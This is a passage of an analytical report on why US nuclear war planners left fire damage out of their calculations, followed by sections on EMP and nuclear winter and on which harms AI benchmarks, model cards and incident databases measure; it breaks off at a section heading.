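She contrasts it with the "percolation" models of the researchers who thought firestorms were unpredictable. Percolation theory is the mathematics of how something spreads through a network. Applied to a city, it treats each building as a point and each gap between buildings as a link that fire may or may not cross. On an endless square grid, a fire always burns out if its probability of crossing each link is below one-half, but may spread without limit if the probability is higher. Near one-half, a small error in estimating the gaps can change the forecast from a few burnt blocks to a burnt district.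 A researcher who starts from such a model will reasonably conclude that fire depends on too many variables to predict.

The two groups also had different customers. Civil defence authorities commissioned much of the work on fire spread, including a four-volume "complete fire-spread model" by Arthur Takata and Frederick Salzberg. They also paid for studies of how fire departments would operate after an attack and how many fires the public could put out. Saving part of a city requires knowing where a fire will spread, whereas a war planner needs to know only whether the target will burn. Eden likewise traces the disagreement partly to the researchers' disciplines and institutions. The division wasn't complete, since Brode's method included some spread and the Defense Nuclear Agency was still paying for research on rates of spread in 1991.

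### The cancellation

Brode's method could not affect any war plan until the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in Omaha adopted it, and the staff kept delaying. In Physics Today (2005), the physicist Zimmerman quoted several passages about the delay from Eden's book. In one, the targeting community asked whether the differences in damage were "sufficient to warrant the time and cost". In another, a decision had to wait "for probably another year" because people wanted additional work. In 1988 Brode received a letter indicating that fire predictions were still a long way off.

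According to Stanford's summary of Eden's book, fire predictions were "nearly incorporated" into war planning in the early 1990s, but Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the staff's deputy director, cancelled further research. Eden dates the decision to 1992. In *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*, Eden (2020) writes that the planners became part of the new Strategic Command that same year, though their work stayed the same.

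According to Burr, Colley had two reasons. He did not believe anyone could predict fire, and he did not think the plans needed to include it: "fire is gravy. Whatever you can get from fire just makes everything worse." He said there was no particular need to measure it because "it's just there".

Only the first of these reasons is about difficulty. If fire is a bonus that the planner can do without, no improvement in Brode's method of predicting it would have changed Colley's mind. The planners of 1961 had defended the omission by saying that fire might not occur, but Colley assumed it would occur and still left it out.

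### Why a workable method was not enough

Colley's second reason makes sense if the only question is whether the target is destroyed. He told Eden that the attack was "already a very, very devastating" one. But fire also affects how many weapons a target needs and how many people die. If fire "makes everything worse", that is a reason to measure it when estimating deaths.

The planners did not routinely ask that last question. Briefings on the war plan reported the percentage of each type of target that the weapons would probably destroy. Eden describes one where someone in the audience asked how many people the plan would kill. The briefer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations", and carried on. Blast alone already produced high percentages, so a fire estimate could raise them only a little. It would mainly have been useful for cutting the number of weapons,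 and the staff had no obvious reason to volunteer for that.

An order from above might have changed this, as the Joint Chiefs' dose limits had led the planners to calculate fallout in the early 1960s. No such order for fire has come to light. Brode and Small had argued in 1983 that none was needed, because a new method "need not wait for changes in national objectives". They were right that planners could have run the calculation under the existing guidance, but they probably underestimated how much the planners needed a reason to run it.

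Brode also could not prove his case by experiment. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Zimmerman points out that this also ended any chance of further large-scale experiments on fire. The earlier tests were of little help. John Lewis, a weapons-effects specialist who had worked on them since 1951, wrote to Physics Today that the testers kept ignition experiments separate from the others to avoid "unwanted synergy". They also mostly blew up theoretical model structures instead of buildings like those in Japan, so the fire damage in the Japanese records "faded in importance". By the 1980s, blast analysts had data from years of instrumented explosions, while Brode had to rely on physical reasoning and the records of cities that had burned in the 1940s, none of them hit by a bomb of more than about 20 kilotons.

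### After 1992

Some research continued. The report that fitted fire to the Vulnerability Number system has a 1994 report number but a 1989 contract, so it may be the last part of the cancelled work. In 1997 the Defense Nuclear Agency's successor gave Brode a lifetime achievement award. In August 2000 he completed an 83-page *Nuclear Fire MetaGuide* for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which by then had taken over weapons-effects research.

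Burr mentions the Pentagon's "apparently more positive interest" in mass fire in the late 1990s. Eden writes that the military was concerned about collateral damage in this period, meaning harm to people and things around a target. She doesn't say that the two were connected. If they were, fire would have returned because planners who had to spare the district around a factory could no longer ignore a fire that would burn it.

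In September 2004, participants at a workshop in Albuquerque re-examined the damage records from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Brode reviewed nuclear fire damage. The Nautilus Institute lists his comments on the event, dated three weeks later, under the title "Fire and the NIAB Workshop, or 'You Can't Get There from Here'", which suggests he was not hopeful. A few months later, in an article that CISAC summarises, Eden allowed that there might be "somewhat greater acceptance" of the physics, but said that physicists' understanding was not enough until it entered the planners' algorithms. In 2006 she wrote that the advocates of counting fire had lost and that this had not changed.

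The public record on adoption more or less ends there. When Burr published his documents in 2004, the papers on the cancellation and on the later interest were classified. Planners may have added fire to the war plans since then, or decided against it again.

### Whether the planners had anything to use

Zimmerman's review of Eden's book makes three objections that bear on whether the omission was reasonable. One is that specialists had long known about fire damage. Hans Bethe, one of the leading physicists of the wartime bomb project, had pointed out before anyone designed a hydrogen bomb that very large weapons would do their damage mainly by fire, and in 1950 he published maps comparing a 10-kiloton explosion with a 10-megaton one. Zimmerman is right, but this makes the omission harder to excuse. Eden asks why the calculation left out something physicists knew, and she never claimed to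 have discovered it herself.

Zimmerman's point about timing is stronger. He writes that no reliable way to compute mass fires existed during the early Cold War, and that the first algorithms appeared in the 1980s. Brode, whom Eden quotes, thought that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958. But he is not a neutral judge, and in his letter to Physics Today he claims only that equal effort on fire from the start might have changed the early planning. We can't know what the unfunded research would have found. The lack of a working method is therefore a fair defence against the charge that planners ignored one during the first three decades, but it doesn't answer the charge that they failed to look for one. Nor does this defence apply to 1992, and Zimmerman accepts in his reply that the targeting agencies in Eden's account did not change "even when new and good information was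 provided".

He also objects that the Pentagon example favours fire because Eden's bomb explodes too low, which wastes some of the blast. His review gave the wrong yield and height for the bomb, but he apologised and restated the objection with the right figures. Blast effects are comparable when burst height grows with the cube root of yield. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet. Eden's weapon has 20 times its yield, and the cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so it should explode at about 5,000 feet instead of 1,500.

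Brode answered that a burst at 1,500 feet suits the target. It would put about 140 psi on the Pentagon, which has several vital levels below ground, whereas a higher burst would do more damage to ordinary buildings across the city. Each man is right about his own question, but Zimmerman's matters more here because Eden uses the example to compare how far blast and fire reach.

The blast-only estimate is still too low after this correction. At four miles from the Pentagon, raising the bomb from 1,500 to 5,000 feet adds only about a tenth of a mile to the path of the light and cuts the heat by about 5 percent, so the fire would cover nearly the same area. The blast would reach further, but the Office of Technology Assessment's figure of 23 square miles for blast already assumes a high burst, and fire still covers about two to three times that area. The unusual height exaggerates the gap between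 blast and fire but doesn't account for all of it.

### Whether the science was settled

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who has studied American weapons scientists, made the more basic objection that Eden had broken a common rule in the sociology of science, which is to try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way, without assuming that one side won because it was right. He argued that she had sided with Brode and with Postol, who had helped her with the book, although her own text is full of evidence that other researchers contested Brode's claims.

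Eden largely concedes the fact and defends the choice. She had meant only to describe two communities that understood fire differently, but one of them persuaded her, because Brode and Postol reasoned from simple physics, matched the historical data, and could explain why their opponents' models worked on too small a scale. The political scientist David Dessler then told her that a continuing argument does not prove that the science is unresolved. She decided to "treat the science as closed", though she admits that the physical world may not behave as the two physicists think. She argues that this did not distort the history because her account never explains an outcome by who had the better science, and could hardly have done so, since the side she agreed with lost.

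Gusterson also questioned the hydrodynamic code that Brode's group had borrowed. Such codes calculate how fluids move and contain adjustable settings, or "knobs", and he suspected that the group had used this one in conditions where nobody had checked it. Eden replied that she had not asked about this while writing the book. After some preliminary research, she thought that fudge factors mattered less in weapons-effects work than in weapons design, because effects researchers want to understand a process and do not have to build something that works. That is a reason to trust the researchers' aims more than their results, since honest researchers can still be wrong about a 300-kiloton fire, which nobody has ever seen.

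Eden was convinced that, for large weapons in or near cities and in most weather, fire usually reaches further than blast and is about as predictable. Gusterson's doubts count against the claim about predictability, since nobody has tested fire predictions as thoroughly as blast predictions. But planners can take fire into account without predicting it as accurately as blast. The hypothetical factory that needed two weapons by blast alone needs only one if fire destroys it in two-thirds of the cases where blast fails. Someone who distrusts Brode's figure can use a lower one. Counting fire damage as zero, as the planners did, would be justified only if fire were so unlikely that it never affected the number of weapons. The sceptics' case, as Eden reports it, was that fire is unpredictable, which does not show that it is that unlikely.

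Gusterson also wanted to know how Britain and the Soviet Union had handled fire. Eden asked historians about Britain and a few retired Russian generals about the Soviet Union, but got no clear answer. That answer is probably the most useful missing evidence. Her explanation would be supported if planners without the American tradition of precision bombing had counted fire using the same physics. If they had also left it out, the difficulty of predicting fire would look like the better explanation.

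### Horror, politics and self-interest

Hughes suggests that officials found fire too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Eden says she considered both possibilities and found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military and no fear that the details of the calculations would reach the public. The government even urged families to practise "fireproof housekeeping" against nuclear attack, which suggests it was not trying to keep them from thinking about fire. Eden accepts that a study of senior Air Force officers might find more moral concern than she found at lower levels.

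Eden's later work shows that planners did avoid thinking about consequences. In 1988 an official told her that after working on targeting long enough, "you have to stop thinking" about what carrying out the options would mean. This fits Hughes's idea of horror, but it applies to nuclear war as a whole, not only to fire. The planners calculated blast every day, even though an official who felt that way would have found blast casualties just as hard to face.

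Hughes explains more in a less noticed remark that scientifically trained professionals are biased towards objective, quantitative methods. He writes that in choosing to plan around blast, they passed over case histories such as the burning of Hamburg. The planners had evidence about fire, but it consisted of descriptions of what had happened to particular cities, which their method could not use.

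Gusterson thought Eden had paid too little attention to presidents, and he linked the 1992 decision to a "notorious lack of imagination" in the first Bush administration. Eden had seen no evidence for this. She thought presidential directives left the military to work out the details of damage calculation largely alone. Her 2020 paper gives the example of the "Blue Book", the planners' own translation of their instructions. For many years, people at higher levels did not know it existed.

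The remaining candidate explanation is self-interest. Zimmerman read the book as alleging a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire in order to buy more weapons. Eden replied in Physics Today that she argues "vigorously against" the idea that organisational interests explain the omission. Brode and Lewis, both insiders, also rejected a conspiracy. Lewis attributed the neglect to "group-think" among people who had too little time between tests to understand their data.

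Her denial of a conspiracy is convincing, but her denial that interests played a part goes further than the evidence. An organisation can benefit from a habit without plotting to, and the benefit can affect whether anyone revises it. Strategic Air Command gained forces and money from high weapons requirements, as one of its own planners' deputy directors later said. Colley's words are evidence against self-interest, since an officer seeking more weapons would be unlikely to volunteer that the attack was already devastating enough. The Pentagon also paid for Brode's research for a decade, which it had little reason to do if it wanted fire kept out. Self-interest therefore looks weak as an explanation of how the omission began, but it may help explain why the planners could turn down a workable method in 1992 with so little consequence for themselves.

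## Electromagnetic pulse and nuclear winter

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines hundreds of miles away. In *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) report that Pentagon researchers tried several times to predict what a pulse would do to particular targets, and eventually classed it as a "bonus effect", much like Vice-Admiral Colley's view that "fire is gravy". They say that the damage calculations behind the war plans never included fire or EMP because both are "difficult to quantify". The planning staff's own 1961 study supports this explanation for fire, but the explanation for EMP is the three writers' judgement in hindsight, and they quote no planner who gave that reason.

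Although the military ignored fire, it did respond to EMP. It left the pulse out of its attack plans but spent decades protecting its own equipment from it.

### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Some street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away, went out at that moment, and other electronics there suffered interference.

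The pulse comes from gamma rays, which knock electrons out of molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field deflects those electrons, and their motion generates a strong electromagnetic field. The pulse from a burst about 500 kilometres above Nebraska would reach all 48 contiguous states. The first part of the pulse lasts billionths of a second and can damage computers and switches. Large weapons also produce a slower part, which drives damaging currents through long power lines.

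The test also disabled satellites, an unexpected effect that took months to appear. Electrons from the explosion became trapped in Earth's radiation belts, where satellites flew through them. Telstar 1, the AT&T satellite that first relayed television signals through space, failed after a few months, and before long every publicly acknowledged satellite had failed.

Physicists could explain the pulse within a few years, but they could not check their model against another explosion because the test ban had ended atmospheric and space tests. The United States had carried out only five high-altitude tests. Brode had the same problem with fire, so a shortage of test data cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon protected its equipment against the pulse but left fire out of its plans.

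### Hardening and decline

One difference is that engineers could imitate a pulse in experiments, but not a burning city. Over the next two decades, the Defense Nuclear Agency had researchers connect powerful electrical sources to antennas, expose military equipment to the resulting fields, and find the level at which it failed. They could then work out how to harden the equipment against a pulse.

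The purpose of the calculation also mattered. A planner who wants to disable an enemy radar with a pulse has to know how the radar is built and whether it is switched on, whereas an engineer protecting an American radar can test it with an EMP simulator. Because a careful attacker doesn't rely on damage that may not happen and a careful defender assumes that it will, the same uncertainty could both keep EMP out of the war plans and justify a large hardening programme.

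That programme shrank in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meanwhile, the equipment was becoming more vulnerable, because newer circuits were smaller and used less power, and the Pentagon was buying more commercial electronics. In 1993 the Pentagon closed EMPRESS II, the only facility that could test a complete large warship. Frankel and colleagues describe the advocates of EMP protection inside the Pentagon as "relatively ineffectual" until Congress took an interest.

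In 2001 Congress set up the EMP Commission to examine the threat to civilian as well as military systems. Its final report, in January 2009, warned that an attack could damage the electricity grid for years and that many people would die as water, food and other services failed. The Pentagon agreed with all the substantive recommendations addressed to it, budgeted for the work and resumed testing major systems. Strategic Command revived a programme to certify that equipment was hardened. But as of 2015, the reviewers found "scant evidence" that the Department of Homeland Security had taken concrete steps to protect the grid.

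### Smoke from burning cities

Planners who leave out fire also leave out the effects of its smoke. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could cut midday summer sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere by a factor of 2 to 150. The following year five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, estimated that a 5,000-megaton war would lower land temperatures to about −20°C within a month, an effect they called "nuclear winter".

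The idea surprised the Pentagon's scientists, even though the Defense Nuclear Agency was already paying Brode to study large urban fires. He was studying what fire would do to targets, so he did not need to track the smoke. However, government researchers at the Livermore weapons laboratory found in a 1983 study that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature", according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. The outside scientists' main contribution may therefore have been to make the problem public, which forced officials to respond.

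Congress held hearings between 1982 and 1985 and ordered the defence secretary to report on the subject. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) discussed deterrence, arms reductions, missile defence and civil defence, and concluded that possible climate effects "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war (quoted in Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*). President Reagan used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence, while Sagan used it to argue for cutting the world's arsenals below a threshold he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the idea of nuclear winter changed American or Soviet nuclear policy.

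The prospect of nuclear winter should have changed at least one plan, the evacuation of cities. In 1985 a consulting firm told the Defense Nuclear Agency that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* (1985). Evacuation can save people from blast and fire, but it doesn't help much if the harvest fails everywhere.

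Research on nuclear winter almost stopped between 1994 and 2006. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical remedies, the mixing of science with politics, and uncertainties that were hard to resolve. In 2007 a group including Alan Robock and Brian Toon revived the subject by studying a much smaller hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. They estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would rise high into the atmosphere and cool the world by an average of 1.25°C.

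In 2018 researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled a similar war and found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot would rise above 12 kilometres, too little to affect temperature significantly. But when they put the full 5 million tonnes into their climate model, it showed cooling of up to 2°C. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much soot the fires would send that high. The Los Alamos team based its fuel estimate on an American suburb, and its critics replied that dense South Asian cities would burn more intensely and send more smoke upwards.

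### The study Congress ordered

This dispute helped bring the subject back to Congress. The physicist Frank von Hippel worked with staff of the House Armed Services Committee to promote a new study, according to the Cape Breton Spectator's *Shining a Light on the Dark Aftermath of Nuclear War* (2021). He said he had no reason to doubt Robock's climate calculations, but he wanted experts to review the assumptions about soot. He was also concerned that the government had ignored the work. Only the House version of the annual defence bill required the study, but the requirement survived negotiations with the Senate.

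Section 3171 of the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (U.S. Congress, 2021) gave the National Academies, which advise the government on science, 18 months to report, and ordered the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to supply the information the Academies needed. *Congress Mandates Studies on Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2021) also describes a less ambitious request, in the previous year's law, for a study of nuclear risks.

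The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* appeared in June 2025, about three years late. It divides the path from a nuclear war to its effects on society into six stages and lists what researchers do not know about each.

| Stage | Main gaps |
|---|---|
| How the weapons are used | Number, timing and targets of the explosions, which depend on human decisions |
| Fire and emissions | How much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much soot results |
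| Rise and spread of smoke | How high the smoke goes and how much of it rain removes |
| Climate, oceans and ozone | Properties of the particles, clouds in heavy smoke, ocean forecasts that rely on one model |
| Ecosystems | Effects of sudden cooling, since most research concerns gradual warming |
| Society and the economy | Food supply, health, trade and how people would behave |

The fire stage shows how large these gaps can be. Researchers can estimate soot by multiplying the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the soot from each kilogram burned. The 2007 work used a baseline of 11 tonnes of fuel per person. A later study of Washington, DC found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes, depending on land use. With the other terms unchanged, that twelvefold difference in fuel means a twelvefold difference in soot.

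The committee set out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and did not estimate their environmental effects. The National Academies call it a "paradox" that the greatest needs for policy lie where the uncertainty is greatest. They recommend that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, but do not rank their recommendations. This is a weakness, because the Los Alamos results suggest that better estimates of how cities burn could resolve much of the dispute over a regional war, while better ocean models probably could not.

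In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) traces the disagreement partly to scientists' employers. University and civilian scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, have generally doubted it. The pattern has exceptions. Livermore's 1983 study found a large effect, and its 2020 study predicted more cooling than Los Alamos had, though for a shorter time than Robock and Toon's group expected. Groups that favour disarmament have also paid for some of the studies that found severe effects.

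The study leaves out radioactive fallout, except where it alters other environmental processes. Congress had asked for an evaluation of "non-fallout atmospheric effects", so the committee didn't make this choice alone. In The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*, a columnist who had written a book on fallout in the Marshall Islands was surprised by the exclusion and guessed that Congress saw no need for more research on radiation because so much already existed. Fallout is unlikely to have been left out for being hard to measure, since Frankel and colleagues think existing tools give reasonable estimates of how much radiation a population would receive. Still, anyone who takes the study as a full account of nuclear war's environmental harm will fail to count the harm from fallout.

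### Accidents, scientists and Congress

Damage to equipment got the quickest practical response. Starfish Prime led to decades of hardening, and a volcanic eruption led to similar work in 1982. A British Airways 747 flew into ash from Mount Galunggung in Indonesia, lost all four engines and descended without power for sixteen minutes before the crew restarted three of them. The Defense Nuclear Agency realised that nuclear explosions near the ground would raise similar clouds, and it warned Strategic Air Command about the danger to its bombers. It then studied for several years how engines cope with dust, which led to protective measures.

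Crutzen and Birks published their paper in the same year. The agency also funded research on nuclear winter, so it did not simply ignore their work. But dust in a jet engine is a far narrower problem than smoke in the world's atmosphere, and engineers could solve it without changes to the war plans.

The remedy also affected how much Congress could achieve. The EMP Commission's military recommendations served the Pentagon's existing goal of keeping its forces working during a nuclear war. The remedies for nuclear winter included having fewer weapons and not targeting cities, and many officials thought deep cuts would weaken deterrence. Congress could order a report on either threat, but the Pentagon did not have much reason of its own to act on one about nuclear winter.

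Ownership was a further obstacle for civilian systems. The Pentagon can require EMP protection in the contracts for equipment it buys, but the Department of Homeland Security does not own the power grid. It is also impossible to put a whole grid in a simulator, and much of the harm would come from failures spreading between power, telephones, banks and water. The EMP Commission obtained two economic analyses of an attack, from the University of Virginia and Sandia National Laboratories. Their results differed by a factor of about ten despite the same starting conditions, and nobody found a clear explanation.

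The difficulty is real, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Frankel and colleagues point out that analysts can begin studying the whole system with a rough percentage of failures, without predicting what will happen to every component. Some precautions require even less information. The largest transformers typically take a year to make and deliver from overseas, so spares would shorten a blackout whichever economic analysis was right, though the two might lead to different conclusions about whether spares were worth the cost.

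The reviewers say that neither the Pentagon nor the responsible civilian agencies had spent much, if anything, on narrowing the uncertainty about what an electromagnetic pulse would do to society. Civilian officials might reasonably have judged a nuclear attack from space too unlikely to justify the expense, but the reviewers describe no such assessment, which others could have checked. Severe solar storms also threaten power grids, however unlikely an attack is. Congress had become interested in both dangers by 2015, but civilian agencies had still provided almost no money for research.

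## Which harms AI tests, model reports and incident records cover

The American war plans rested on one damage calculation, so anyone with access could check whether it included fire. AI risk assessment has no single calculation to check, so several research groups have counted which harms appear in scientific papers, public tests, developers' reports and accident records. Their counts differ, and a harm that looks neglected in one source can look well covered in another.

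### Nearly 800 measures

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures that computer scientists have proposed for checking whether AI systems follow ethical principles. A measure is any procedure that produces a number, such as the ratio of loan approvals between two groups of applicants. The measures come from 257 papers, which the team found by searching two large computing libraries for work from January 2017 to August 2023 and by following citations and expert suggestions. The team matched the measures to 11 principles and recorded which part of the system each one assesses and what harm it might warn of. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures separately and then agreed on a common approach. The lead author coded most of the rest, so the categories depend a fair amount on one person's judgement.

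Fairness (367), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84) account for about 90 percent of the measures. The other seven principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, have 79 measures combined.

The measures look more evenly spread when sorted by type of harm, though the category names are broader than what the measures cover. Harm to relations between people has 231 measures, harm to society 205, unfair allocation of money or opportunities 198, stereotyped or demeaning portrayals 104, and systems that work worse for some groups 53. All 205 societal measures concern either environmental damage or loss of information, and those on loss of information mostly assess whether users can understand how a system reached its answer. None covers political, cultural or socio-economic harm.

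Even a harm with many measures may have no usable threshold. Only 213 of the 791 measures came with a criterion for telling a good result from a bad one. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later suffered. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, and it does not show who read them or what happened next. Only a few papers, which track energy use and emissions, explained how to use a measure for long-term monitoring.

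The search ended in August 2023, so it misses most of the work on today's chatbots. It covers what researchers proposed, which may be quite different from what companies use.

### Model cards, research and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks that developers report in model cards, the short documents they publish alongside their models. In July 2024 the team downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96 percent of those sections were exact copies of others. About 53,000 were the template, left blank.

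The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks and sort them into seven categories. They compared these with 967 risks in the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 43 academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteer editors compile from news reports.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
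|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | not given | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | not given | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The two missing figures must add up to about 40 percent.

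Rao and colleagues conclude that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents and that both developers and researchers overlook them. The two categories are the largest only when combined, at 35 percent of incidents. When categories are counted separately, discrimination ranks first and system failures second. The claim that these harms are overlooked is convincing for malicious use among developers, since it accounts for 22 percent of incidents but only 4 percent of developers' mentions. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 percent of incidents. The team suggests that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on how people choose to use a model. One video model's card includes the warning that it "outputs realistic faces" but does not explain what harm could result.

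The gap for misinformation is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 83 percent of the time, and many of its errors involved malicious use and misinformation. Such errors could easily produce the three-point difference between developers and incidents. The team also counted every copied risk section, so a few widely copied cards strongly influence the developers' column. Hugging Face hosts models from individuals as well as large companies, so these percentages are weak evidence of what Google or Anthropic tests.

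### What gets into an incident database

The comparison treats incidents as the harms that experts should have foreseen. But an incident normally enters the database because a journalist has written about it, which requires an event with a date, a victim and a visible connection to AI. A deepfake scam has all of these, but a slow fall in the quality of work has no date, and someone who never learns that an algorithm rejected their job application cannot tell a journalist about it.

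Rao and colleagues note that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, and they call researchers' attention to these harms forward-looking. They therefore interpret similar mismatches between incidents and expert concern in opposite ways, as a blind spot when incidents exceed concern, as with fraud, and as foresight when concern exceeds incidents, as with economic harm. Both interpretations may be correct, but confirming them requires other evidence.

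Newer figures show the same pattern more strongly. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 export from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reports from the AI Incident Database. Of the 1,498 incidents, 567 (38 percent) involve malicious actors, a category that now leads alone. Another 314 involve system failures, 243 discrimination and toxic content, 196 misinformation, 112 privacy and security, and 42 human-computer interaction. Only 24 (1.6 percent) involve social, economic and environmental harm.

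That last figure is a reason to be cautious about all of these percentages. Four percent of the 869 earlier incidents is about 35, which is more than the tracker found in a collection almost twice the size. Past incidents do not disappear, so the two teams must have classified them differently. A rare category's percentage can depend more on how a team classifies incidents than on what happened.

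Incident totals are also hard to interpret, because they can't be turned into a rate of harm without knowing how much AI was used. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law requires reports only above a high threshold. They also take the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. Far more people used AI in 2025 than in 2023, and more journalists covered it, so the rise may have other causes too.

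Williams and Scurrell argue that someone has to monitor AI systems after release to notice slow harms. Dependence on a chatbot, for example, may build up over months, so a test that scores single answers before release cannot detect it. They cite a finding that only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) reports that 69 percent of real-world AI harms arise when people interact with a system, but less than 10 percent of safety evaluations look at such interaction. The two figures come from separate earlier studies, so the ratio between them is rough. About a quarter of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concerned the interaction between users and outputs, so interaction seems more neglected in safety testing than in academic work on ethics.

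### Benchmarks set against the European list

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which anyone can score a model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. They compared six benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in total, with 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies from the code. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model whose labels best matched theirs, labelled the rest.

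| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
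| Automated AI research | 0 |

The large question counts overstate how well these harms are tested. Nearly 89,000 of the questions about falsehoods come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, because the labelling counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a made-up fact. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96 percent of the questions about bias. The team calculates that 88 percent of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but this includes questions about falsehoods and bias, which it counts as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, a third of one percent of the total, directly test persuasion or deception.

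The zeros in Prandi and colleagues' study show only that widely used public question sets barely cover help with weapons and automated AI research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test for both before major releases. Prandi and colleagues chose their six benchmarks mainly from developers' public documents and left out coding tests and confidential evaluations. They also left out SecureBio, a test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, although their own survey of those documents lists it. The thin public coverage is still a weakness, because outsiders can rerun a public benchmark but have to rely on a company's account of a private one.

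The harms these questions cover are almost the reverse of those the companies' safety frameworks cover. More than 56,000 questions test for bias, but none of the three frameworks sets a threshold for it. Automated AI research has thresholds but no questions. Bias lacks a threshold because the frameworks cover only severe harms, not because it is hard to measure.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a newer system that has narrowed the gap. It runs 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the four systemic risks that the EU code prioritises. Its builders linked each benchmark to a harm and each harm to a risk, and they limited the number of items from each benchmark so that no single one, such as BBQ, could dominate the results. Public tests therefore exist for all four risks. The builders chose the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest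 evidence, so the count does not show how common such tests are. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the code's four risks make almost no reference to fundamental rights. A model could therefore pass every test without anyone examining most of its effects on people's rights.

### Developers' reports and outsiders' tests

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 developer reports, published when a model was released, with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each report or source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means nothing was reported on the subject, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means results with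 little explanation, and 3 means a detailed evaluation.

Developers scored an average of 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from how the team gathered its sources. It found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so an outsider who ignored privacy would not appear under privacy, while a developer who ignored it scored 0. The comparison shows that there are detailed tests that developers do not report, but not that the typical outsider is three times as thorough.

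The changes over time compare developers' reports only with other developers' reports, so they avoid this problem. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for environmental costs, and those released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some quarters contain only a handful of models, so a change from one quarter to the next means little, but the environmental decline lasted for years. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Only 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

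These scores reflect how much a report disclosed. A detailed account of a poor test would still get a 3.

### Difficulty, cost, interest or fashion

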